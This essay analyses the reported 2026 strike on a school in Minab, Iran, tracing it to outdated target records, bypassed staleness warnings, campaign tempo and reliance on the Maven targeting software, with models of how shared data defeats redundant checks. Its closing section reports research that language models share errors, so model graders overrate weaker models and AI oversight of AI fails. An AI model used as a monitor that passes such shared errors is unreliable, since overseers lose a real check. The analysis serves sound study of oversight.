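The 2019 note did not reach the commanders, but CNN's sources say a more general warning did. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July 2026), Zachary Cohen writes that important databases carried warnings that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Senior commanders bypassed those warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the error.

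If this is right, some commanders knew they were working with old data, but that does not mean they knew this building was a school. Reports do not say how many Iranian targets had such a warning, and if hundreds did, the one at Minab would not have stood out. To act on every warning, commanders would have needed more analysts, more time or a shorter list. The time pressure came from the date set for the attack, since the naval base was fixed and commanders could otherwise have waited a few days for a new photograph.

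US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, an analysis for Newsweek. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and roughly 430 a day over the month. The monthly average is close to the rate the IDF reported for its first 35 days in Gaza.

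### The strike and the number of dead

The children were in class when the missiles hit. A UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A reconstruction by the news agency AP (2026) reported at least one US missile. The New York Times found that a precision weapon severely damaged the school at about the same time as others hit the base, and that the base came under attack again within about two hours.

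A video from Iran's Mehr News Agency, which the newspaper verified, shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. But President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the school strike. Two days later he said he did not know enough about the strike and would accept the results of the inquiry. Lonsdorf (2026) reported in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* that an unnamed US official told NPR a preliminary Pentagon assessment had found the United States at fault.

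Iranian officials gave several different death tolls in March. Volker Türk (2026), the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, cited a reported figure of 168 to the Human Rights Council that month. The local prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, later listed the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026).

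| Deaths | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 150 students | Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | Ali and Stewart, March |
| At least 165, mostly children | Iranian officials | Lonsdorf, March |
| At least 175, mostly children | Iranian officials | The New York Times, March |
| 168 pupils, teachers, staff and others | Reports cited by the UN human rights chief | Türk, March |
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media | Cohen, July |
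| 157, including 123 children | UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes, October |
| 156, including 120 pupils | The Minab prosecutor | Crust News, October |

The last two counts are the best available because they are more detailed than the early figures and come from two separate bodies, yet differ by only one death. The state media toll of 182 is hard to reconcile with them and may result from a mix-up, since 168 appears elsewhere as the total for adults and children together. Many reports describe a girls' school, but the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.

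### What a military label does to a casualty estimate

No public evidence shows what casualty estimate, if any, the US military made before the strike. The US method as published in 2015 can be used to work out how the label would have affected an estimate, though the rules may have changed since.

The method counts people in the buildings around a target and normally leaves out the target itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, a school has 10,000 square feet of floor, all of it close to the point of impact, and the density table gives 20 people per 1,000 square feet by day. If the school stands beside the target, it adds 200 expected casualties to the estimate for a daytime strike. If the school is the target and its record has a military code, it adds none. An analyst could follow every step correctly and still report a low figure for a strike on a full school.

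The label also affects the no-strike list. A database query for schools would have missed the Minab building, so checking the target list against the no-strike list would have found no conflict.

A correct label could also have changed the attack on the base. The school was less than 100 yards away, so analysts would probably have had to count its pupils when estimating the harm from strikes on the nearest naval buildings. The estimate would have been high by day and close to zero at night, which is a strong reason to strike at night or use a smaller weapon.

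Imagery from 2019 would be far older than the 2015 rules allow for estimates. This is a weak hint that nobody made a full estimate of this building's surroundings, or that the people who made it worked separately from those who identified the target. The age limit does not cover the records that identify a target, so staff may have used the old images only for the identification. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site beforehand, and it linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

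### The dispute over AI

Within days, many people suspected that AI was involved. The Pentagon had just quarrelled publicly with the AI company Anthropic, whose language model Claude works with the Maven Smart System. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven or other AI had identified the school as a target.

Investigators looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs had caused the error. Early on, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that they saw the error as a common human mistake. They also said that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

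Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who build target lists for missing publicly available information about the school and small changes in satellite images. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed site that planners had known about for years. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it.

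Later accounts described a larger role for the software. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that the school was one of these targets.

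In Bloomberg's investigation, as reported by EconoTimes, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They said that some CENTCOM staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists had taken minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the unpublished findings attribute the strike to flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI.

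In all these accounts, the false label was in the records before any software used it. They differ on whether people would have caught it without Maven. According to Albergotti, reviewers had so little reason to doubt the label that they would probably have missed the error anyway. Bloomberg's sources suggest that some staff checked less carefully because the recommendation came from Maven. Those sources took part in the review and spoke months later, so on this point they deserve more weight than outsiders who spoke in March. But The New York Times also relied on people briefed on the inquiry, and without the report nobody outside can tell whether the investigators changed their minds or different officials emphasised different things.

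Albergotti's claim that AI could have prevented the strike is plausible, but nobody is known to have tried using AI that way here. The military had Maven, language models and software for comparing satellite images, but the school stayed on the list. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check would run on every target, whether or not a reviewer doubted it.

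A third group thinks the argument over blame misses the larger problem. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that the Defense Department used a deeply flawed process to select targets, and that this matters more than whether the process included AI. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the 2022 study on AI and civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI simply copies current military tasks, he said, "it can speed up that type of error". He thought whether anyone checks the result afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine decides. He added that militaries do not get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

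The underlying failure appears to be old. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because it used outdated maps. No language model or targeting platform was involved. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

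The earlier case shows that an old record can cause such a strike without AI, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference at Minab. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. He said that because software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations, design flaws can easily cause outsized problems. The most defensible reading is that old data caused the error, and that speed and probably trust in Maven made it harder to catch.

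David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. No published account contradicts him, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. He did not say how long that person looked at the target or what information was on the screen.

### The inquiry and the UN's finding

The US military had evidence within a week that it was responsible. It assesses strike damage in stages, and by then it had completed the first two, which established, among other things, whether the missile had hit its intended target. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to explain what happened. As of early July, nobody had ordered this review for Minab, though Cohen's sources said leaders almost always order one immediately after a noteworthy strike.

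In March, the Pentagon announced a separate investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM whom it has not named. The general submitted the findings to CENTCOM in April. A US official told CNN that this investigation was meant to replace the third-stage review and that the two could not run at once, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead if leaders had wanted them to. The official said the delay after April was due to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

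According to Cohen's sources, CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see the information from interviews with service members. Commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

The sources also suggested a political motive. In 2025 a third-stage DIA review of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, which angered the White House. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. One source said the Pentagon was "in damage control" after Minab and did not want a repeat. The US official's explanation does not include this motive, and no published document supports either version.

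Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). By June Trump was saying that mistakes happen in war and that nobody had hit the school on purpose. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence might have led to the strike, but that he did not think a conclusive report was possible. Lawmakers again demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was no justification for withholding an unclassified account.

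The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to Shalev. Crust News reports that the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" and the US failure to correct the old database entry worse than "mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

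The mission also rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had missed. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for Antiwar.com, describes this as a conclusion that the US intentionally targeted the school building. That is consistent with the preliminary US finding that officers used old data to draw up the building's coordinates. They could have targeted the building without knowing it was a school. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that the United States would not deliberately target civilians.

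Much of the legal dispute is therefore about how serious the failure to check was. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, published in Lawfare, the legal commentator Rona (2026) writes that the mission viewed the strike as an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. CNN's report of the bypassed warnings would matter if the Pentagon's findings confirmed it, because it is harder to call an error an honest mistake if the people responsible knew the data were old and had time to check.

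Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth on 13 October and asked for a release date by 26 October. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

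## Why does old information do more damage when the process is fast?

The label on the Minab school was wrong for years, but it harmed nobody until planners used it. In a fast campaign, planners use many more old records before anyone has time to recheck them, and many more strikes follow before news of the first mistake reaches the people choosing targets.

### Two clocks

A building's use usually changes over years, for example when an army closes a barracks or a developer converts a factory into flats. The people inside change over hours, as they go to work, come home or take in relatives. A record can therefore be recent enough for one purpose but too old for another. A satellite photograph from two months ago is reasonable evidence that a barracks is still a barracks, but it cannot show who is sleeping there tonight. A phone signal from ten minutes ago may place a man at an address without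 showing that the ground floor has become a clinic.

US rules allow the records that identify a target to be much older than the photographs used in casualty estimates, which can be at most 90 days old. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA target analyst who said in a documentary that internal rules required a review of developed targets every three to five years. Neither limit ensures current information about the people inside a target on a given night. The US method estimates their number from the averages in its density tables, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands in 2009 to keep current.

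### How quickly a target list ages

Suppose that each year a share *h* of the correct records goes wrong because the sites change use. After one year, a share of 1 − h is still correct, and after two years (1 − h)². If the changes happen evenly through the year, the share of records that are wrong after *t* years is:

share wrong = 1 − exp(−ht)

With h at 2 percent and t at seven years, ht is 0.14 and the share of targets that are wrong is about 13 percent, or about 130 in 1,000. The 2 percent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it.

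| Sites changing use each year (illustrative) | Wrong per 1,000 after 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 49 | 68 | 95 |
| 2% | 58 | 95 | 131 | 181 |
| 5% | 139 | 221 | 295 | 393 |

The model is crude. A barracks that becomes an arms depot is still a lawful target, so h should count only changes that would alter the decision to strike. The rate also differs between sites, and even between buildings on one site, as at Minab.

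The age t must be measured from the last time somebody properly looked at the site, which may be long before the last review. US Senator Kaine wrote to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after an analyst raised concerns in 2019. A reviewer who confirms an old label without new evidence updates the record's date but not its information.

Tempo affects how many of the errors in a target list someone catches before a strike. It isn't part of the formula, so if 13 percent of a list is wrong, that share is the same whether the air force works through the list in a day or a year.

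### The backlog at the start of a campaign

In peacetime, keeping a target list current is steady work. A staff with 10,000 developed targets and a five-year review cycle has to check five or six a day. When a campaign opens, planners need hundreds or thousands of those records at once, and each one needs a new review.

Before the strikes on Iran, more than a thousand potential targets needed reassessment and approval, according to the Bloomberg investigation quoted in Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff finished in days the kind of work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

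Suppose 25 analysts each work 12 hours a day, and a thorough check of one site takes four hours. They can check 75 sites a day, so 1,000 sites would take about 13 days. If the attack is five days away, they can check 375 sites thoroughly and leave 625 unchecked. At the 13 percent rate, about 80 of those 625 would be wrong. Or they can spend 90 minutes on each of the 1,000 sites, which gives every site a recent review but none the full check.

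The backlog can keep growing after the first day. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If analysts checked 75 records a day, the number of unchecked records in use would rise by about 265 a day, or by less if crews returned to sites that analysts had already checked.

Militaries also tend to enter a war with records that are already out of date. In the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), the CIA director told Congress that database upkeep was often the first activity agencies cut when resources were tight, and that they had long diverted people from it to support current operations. A war increases the demands of current operations, so it draws analysts away from the records just as planners start to use them. The former DIA analyst gave a similar account of Iran. He said that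 only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets there had ever been fully developed. Staff updated even those far more slowly than the rules required, he said, and the agency's leaders found this acceptable. This is one man's testimony, but it fits what Tenet said about the same kind of database 27 years earlier.

### Learning from the first mistake

In the seventh week of the 1999 Kosovo campaign, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the CIA had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. An official at the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999) said the campaign had struck about 270 targets so far, or roughly six a day. He said this was the first case he knew of in which choosing the wrong building had caused unintended casualties.

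Three days after the bombing, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, publicly explained the mistake and the measures to prevent a repeat, according to the Defense.gov article *Cohen: Accidental Embassy Bombing Won't Halt Allied Force* (1999). In those three days, NATO would have hit fewer than 20 new targets at six a day, or about 1,000 at the average US rate in Iran. The official at the briefing also said that staff did not need to fix the whole database at once, because they could recheck the records around each target as they picked it. Analysts can do that much more easily for six targets a day than for 340.

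Cohen reported for CNN that the damage assessments pointing to American responsibility for the Minab strike took up to a week. At the average rate, US forces would have hit about 2,400 targets in that week, and probably more, since the opening days were busier. Commanders could have suspected a problem within hours, when the news media reported the destroyed school. But a report of a destroyed school does not show whether a missile went astray or a record was wrong, and only a wrong record is a reason to recheck the rest of the list.

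By late September, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, but it cannot correct outdated entries in the official databases.

Feedback can be too slow even within a single attack. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) describes reports that the head of the Minab school moved pupils into a prayer room after the first hit and called their parents, and that the next missile struck that room. Just Security counts three hits, while the UN mission later counted two missiles. Nobody has established whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes or whether the sequence was programmed beforehand.

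A slower campaign gives people more time to correct mistakes, though they may still fail to do so. Three days before the Belgrade bombing, an intelligence officer who had heard of the target by chance telephoned the task force in Naples to say that the arms agency was probably a block away. That evening he found information that supported his view, but he left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he came back on 7 May, the building was on that night's list, and by the time he reached somebody in Naples the aircraft was on its way. Tenet said that nobody had told the senior managers who might have stopped the strike. The officer had almost enough time to correct the mistake, but if planners had assembled and bombed the target within a day, he would probably have learned of it only afterwards.

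Nor did the lesson last. A year later Tenet called the bombing a "painful wake-up call" about keeping databases current, according to FAS (2000).

### From an old label to a low casualty estimate

An outdated record of a nearby building can distort the casualty estimate even when the target's own record is correct. Suppose a 10,000-square-foot warehouse next to a target was converted into flats three years ago, but the record still lists a warehouse. The analyst looks up the density for warehouses at night, say 0.2 people per 1,000 square feet, and gets an estimate of two casualties. The density for flats is 3 per 1,000 square feet, which would give 30. (These numbers are invented, and the casualty factor is 1.0.) If the threshold for sending a strike to a higher commander is 10, the outdated record keeps this strike from being sent up.

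The label determines the building type, the building type determines the occupancy, and the occupancy determines the expected casualties. Separate figures for day and night, a newly updated table, and software that does the multiplication in a second help only if the label has led the analyst to the right row of the table.

In Belgrade, every database that included the Chinese embassy placed it at its old address, about four miles away. The data showed no sensitive buildings near the target, so the analysts who assessed collateral damage found none. Tenet explained that the agencies had built the databases "to catalog targets not non-targets", so embassies got little attention. A change from military building to school is therefore especially risky, because the building moves from the better-kept part of the records to the part that fewer people maintain.

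A low casualty estimate based on an old label can make a strike look proportionate. The legal analysis in Just Security therefore examines whether any such estimate at Minab rested on adequate precautions. It finds the use of years-old data hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible, because the site was fixed and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. Time pressure can excuse some missed checks, since the law judges feasibility partly by the time available, but it is a weaker excuse when the attacker chose the date.

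### How dates and doubts disappear

A careful analyst who knows that an identification is seven years old would treat it as less certain than a new one, but its age is often lost as the target moves towards approval.

In 1999, a CIA officer located the arms agency with a map technique that gives only an approximate position. Three meetings reviewed the target without discussing how he had found it. In Tenet's words, the misidentification "took on the mantle of fact". The CIA's target package contained no caution about the location, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate and had little reason to check it again.

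In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, dolos (2026), a former intelligence officer who served in that war, writes that the attack plan labelled the embassy "Belgrade Warehouse 1". The slide that staff showed President Clinton looked more authoritative than the evidence behind it justified. dolos also explains that old entries tend to stay unchanged because a reviewer with hundreds of targets to get through finds it easier to leave an assessment alone than to argue for changing it. His account of how this might have happened at Minab is speculation, as he acknowledges.

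Software can quickly obscure how old its information is. Suppose a program combines a database entry from 2012, a photograph from 2019 and a radio intercept from last week into one score, and shows the building as a red symbol on a map. The score may be high because the intercept is recent, even though it came from the base next door. Or suppose an analyst was 95 percent sure of a building's use seven years ago. If that confidence should lose an illustrative 2 percent of its value each year, it would now be about 83 percent, but a stored score stays at 95 unless it is programmed to decline. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that a single interface over many layers of processing makes it hard for operators to question where data came from or how good they are.

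Users may also take a missing warning as a sign that the data are fresh. Some CENTCOM personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence on potential targets, according to Bloomberg's sources, as quoted by Drone Wars. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract terms.

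Displaying the dates would not have been enough on its own if, as CNN's sources say, commanders bypassed warnings about old data.

### When speed keeps information fresh

Supporters of faster targeting can reply that delay also makes information stale. If planners wait 45 days for approval, as a retired general said they sometimes did in Syria in 2015, everything in the file is 45 days older when the aircraft takes off.

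This argument is strong for people and vehicles. The ageing formula works in hours as well as years. If there is a 10 percent chance each hour that a man leaves a house, the chance that he has gone is about 5 percent after half an hour and 50 percent after seven hours. Seven hours is roughly the gap in the Gaza case where the man had moved before the bomb fell, and a faster process would have made that error less likely. Software can also watch for changes during the gap. CNA, a US research organisation, suggests a tool that would detect when a civilian car has taken the place of the vehicle a crew was following.

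A faster process prevents very few errors when the target is a fixed building with an inherited label. If 2 percent of labels become wrong each year, taking a week off the process for a seven-year-old record would prevent about one error per 3,000 targets. Even the 45-day wait in Syria would add only two or three wrong labels per 1,000. Almost all of the record's age built up before planning began, and only a new look at the site can bring it up to date. A rule that made old records expire would force somebody to check the site again.

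Speed keeps data fresh when a new sighting starts the process and provides the information the strike depends on. A live drone picture can confirm that a truck is still on the road, but not that the men in it are fighters. In the Gaza home strikes, the alert that a man had come home could be recent while the list of residents dated from before the war. Striking sooner would have made it more likely that he was there, but would not have corrected the software's estimate of how many people were with him.

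Software could also help with fixed sites if militaries used the time it saves for checking. If software cuts a thorough check from four hours to one, the 25 analysts in the example can review 300 sites a day instead of 75, and finish 1,000 in less than four days. But if commanders respond by asking for four times as many targets, the analysts need as long to check the whole list as before, with four times as many wrong records in use.

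## Why do separate checks fail together when they draw on the same data?

A second check is useful only if it can catch errors the first one missed, so it has to be able to fail for different reasons. If one analyst looks up a building in the database and reads "barracks", a colleague who looks up the same entry will also read "barracks", whatever the building is now. A colleague who instead watched the gate at eight in the morning might see children going in. Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they depend on the same thing.

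A check that uses new evidence helps only if that evidence can reveal the likely mistake. In Gaza, the reported voice check on suspected junior militants used evidence that did not come from the software that had picked the name. But it could confirm only that the target was male, so it could not detect the mistake one officer thought most common, in which a son or brother had the target's phone.

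### What the casualty estimate takes for granted

The casualty estimate relies on the earlier identification of the target, even though it uses a different method from the nomination and is meant to find civilians. As the law professor Gregory McNeal notes in a guest post for Lawfare, it starts from a target already identified "with reasonable certainty". If a school has been mistaken for a barracks, the later steps can show that a strike would endanger the clinic next door without revealing the mistake.

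A small doubt about whether a target is labelled correctly can matter more than everything else in the casualty estimate. Suppose the estimate for neighbouring buildings is two casualties, and there is a 5 percent chance that the target is a school with 200 people inside. That chance adds 10 expected casualties, raising the total from 2 to 12. The published US method has no step for adding them. One defence is that a doubtful target should never have reached the estimate, but this works only if somebody noticed the doubt.

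When a database entry wrongly labels a building as military, the civilian casualty estimate also leaves out the people inside. The commander then sees an approved target and a low casualty figure, which seem to support each other even though both come from the same entry.

### How often the identification is wrong

The best data on this come from CNA, whose analysts have studied about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere. They used military records and, where they could, press and civil society reports. Lewis and Ilachinski recount that US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were near a valid target. Between 2006 and 2008 the military tried several measures to reduce the harm, but incidents kept rising. CNA's analysis showed that in about half the cases, the people the military had targeted were themselves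 civilians.

CNA (2018) attributes about half of all US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. In another, a helicopter crew attacked a convoy carrying women and children because it believed it was preventing an attack. Even a flawless estimate of the harm to bystanders would not have helped in either case.

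Lewis and Ilachinski divide these errors into two kinds. In a misperception, soldiers read a person's appearance or behaviour as a threat. In a misassociation, they attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong people. For example, a surveillance crew may lose a combatant's car in traffic and follow a civilian's car instead. An out-of-date building record resembles a misassociation because the information was true of the previous occupants.

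The one-half figure may not hold for a campaign against fixed buildings. In Afghanistan the enemy wore no uniform, and many incidents involved troops who had to judge people on the spot. The 1999 Kosovo campaign was a different kind of war. John Hamre, then the US deputy secretary of defence, told Congress that it had involved 30 cases of unintended damage among more than 900 targets (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). In 10 of them the bomb hit the intended target but also killed civilians. Four, including the Chinese embassy, involved the wrong target, and two were mechanical failures. The military had not yet established the cause of the other 14, so between 4 and 18 of the 30 could have involved the wrong target.

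CNA (2024) drew on more than 2,000 cases to identify four general types of failure behind civilian harm, one of which was "cognitive bias and false assumptions". A second reviewer can correct a false assumption only if they start from a different one.

### Putting a number on shared failure

Engineers in the nuclear and railway industries use a simple model for backup systems that can fail together, and it also works for checks on a target list. Say that each of two checks misses a share Q of the wrong entries. A fraction β (beta) of those misses has a cause that affects both checks, and the rest occur independently. A wrong entry can get past both checks through the shared cause, with probability βQ, or because each check misses it separately, with probability ((1 − β)Q)². Together:

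share missed by both ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 50 entries are wrong and each check misses 20 percent of them, so Q is 0.2. One check alone lets 10 wrong entries through. If a second check is fully independent, β is 0 and two get through. If β is 0.75, the formula gives 0.15 + 0.0025, or about 15 percent, and between seven and eight get through. The table adds a third check, on the assumption that a shared cause defeats all three.

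| β | Wrong entries left after one check | After two checks | After three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a β of 0.75, the third check catches almost nothing that the first two miss. Better analysts would help, but less than one might expect. If training halved the miss rate of both checks to 10 percent, nearly four wrong entries would still get through, about twice as many as would get past two independent checks that each miss 20 percent.

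These values are illustrative. Engineers often estimate β from a checklist about how a system is designed and run, but there is no such estimate for military targeting. A single β also hides a large difference between kinds of error. It is low for a mistyped coordinate, which a colleague with a photograph has a good chance of noticing, but close to 1 for a mistake in the record that everyone consults. At Minab, the mistake was in the shared record, and the note that could have corrected it was in a tool with no link to the official database.

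### Several databases, one omission

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how checks can fail together even when staff consult several sources. By Tenet's account, the CIA had a street address for the headquarters of the Yugoslav arms agency, but no coordinates. An intelligence officer consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the headquarters or the embassy's current location. The officer then used an approximate method to locate the headquarters and identified a building about 300 metres away from it, which the embassy had moved into in 1996.

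Staff then checked the location against several databases, but nobody had entered the embassy's new address in any of them. The databases all showed no protected building nearby, which looked like confirmation but was weak evidence because they shared the same gap. Checking ten more databases with that gap would have produced the same result.

The later reviews had a similar weakness. Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered in the database. Tenet called this process "circular". A match could not show that the coordinates belonged to the arms agency.

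Satellite images were a separate source, but they did not help either, because the embassy could pass for an ordinary office building from above. Tenet said the images showed no flags, seals or clear markings.

The correct information was available inside the government. US officials had visited the embassy at its new site, and some CIA and Defense Department employees knew where it was, but none of them took part in the review. A 1997 intelligence report gave the right address, but the report was about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. The officer who happened to hear of the target and telephoned Naples was better placed than the official reviewers because he remembered separate information from a few years earlier. Representative Julian Dixon said at the hearing that even if the officer had stopped the bombing, that would not have vindicated the system.

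Two months before the bombing, Tenet wrote in a secret document that the databases needed to be ready for the military's day-to-day use, rather than updated only in a major crisis, according to *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000).

Hamre defended the wider process, saying that this was the only one of the 900 targets that staff had misidentified during target development and that the system had worked for 99.9 percent of them. That figure can include only the errors that came to light, and a mistaken strike on an ordinary warehouse may go unnoticed, unlike one on an embassy. Hamre also concluded that the no-strike system was inadequate because it depended on databases that nobody kept sufficiently up to date.

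The US government gave China the same account of three basic failures, which appears in Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015). Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* reports that Beijing did not accept the explanation. Tenet told Congress that nobody had knowingly targeted the embassy.

### Independent people, similar mistakes

Separate data would have solved much of the problem in Belgrade, but people can make the same mistake without sharing any data. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same software separately and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Airbus used a form of it with two programs in the flap controls of its A310, and Swedish railways used one for signals, which turned red if the two programs disagreed.

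Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more test cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million.

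Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 tests, a figure calculated from the test statistic in the paper. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of those tests. By chance alone, the two would be expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles always gives the same result as comparing the angles, but the results can differ when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when they form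 an angle of 180 degrees.

About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offer two possible reasons. Some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or debugging and testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second reason also applies to target lists, early checks will remove the errors that are easy to spot and leave those that the next reviewer is also most likely to miss.

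The experiment has limits, most of which its authors point out. It used one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. The authors found that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but they did not conclude that the method was useless.

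### Language models that agree on the wrong answer

Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make it easy to produce many versions of a program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A military could similarly use one language model to propose targets and another to review them. The second model's value would depend on whether the two make different mistakes.

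In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. One collection contained 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and another contained 349 models' answers to about 12,000. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. In the first collection this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In the second it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent.

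Unlike β, this measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. It still matters for checking, because a person who sees two models give different wrong answers has a reason to look again, but gets no warning when both give the same wrong answer.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistakes.

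*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, using a different measure of similarity. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, a better model will miss fewer errors but will be less useful as a check on another good model than its accuracy suggests.

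When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the others outvoted it too often. The test used examination questions, and the size of the effect could be quite different for intelligence reports or satellite images.

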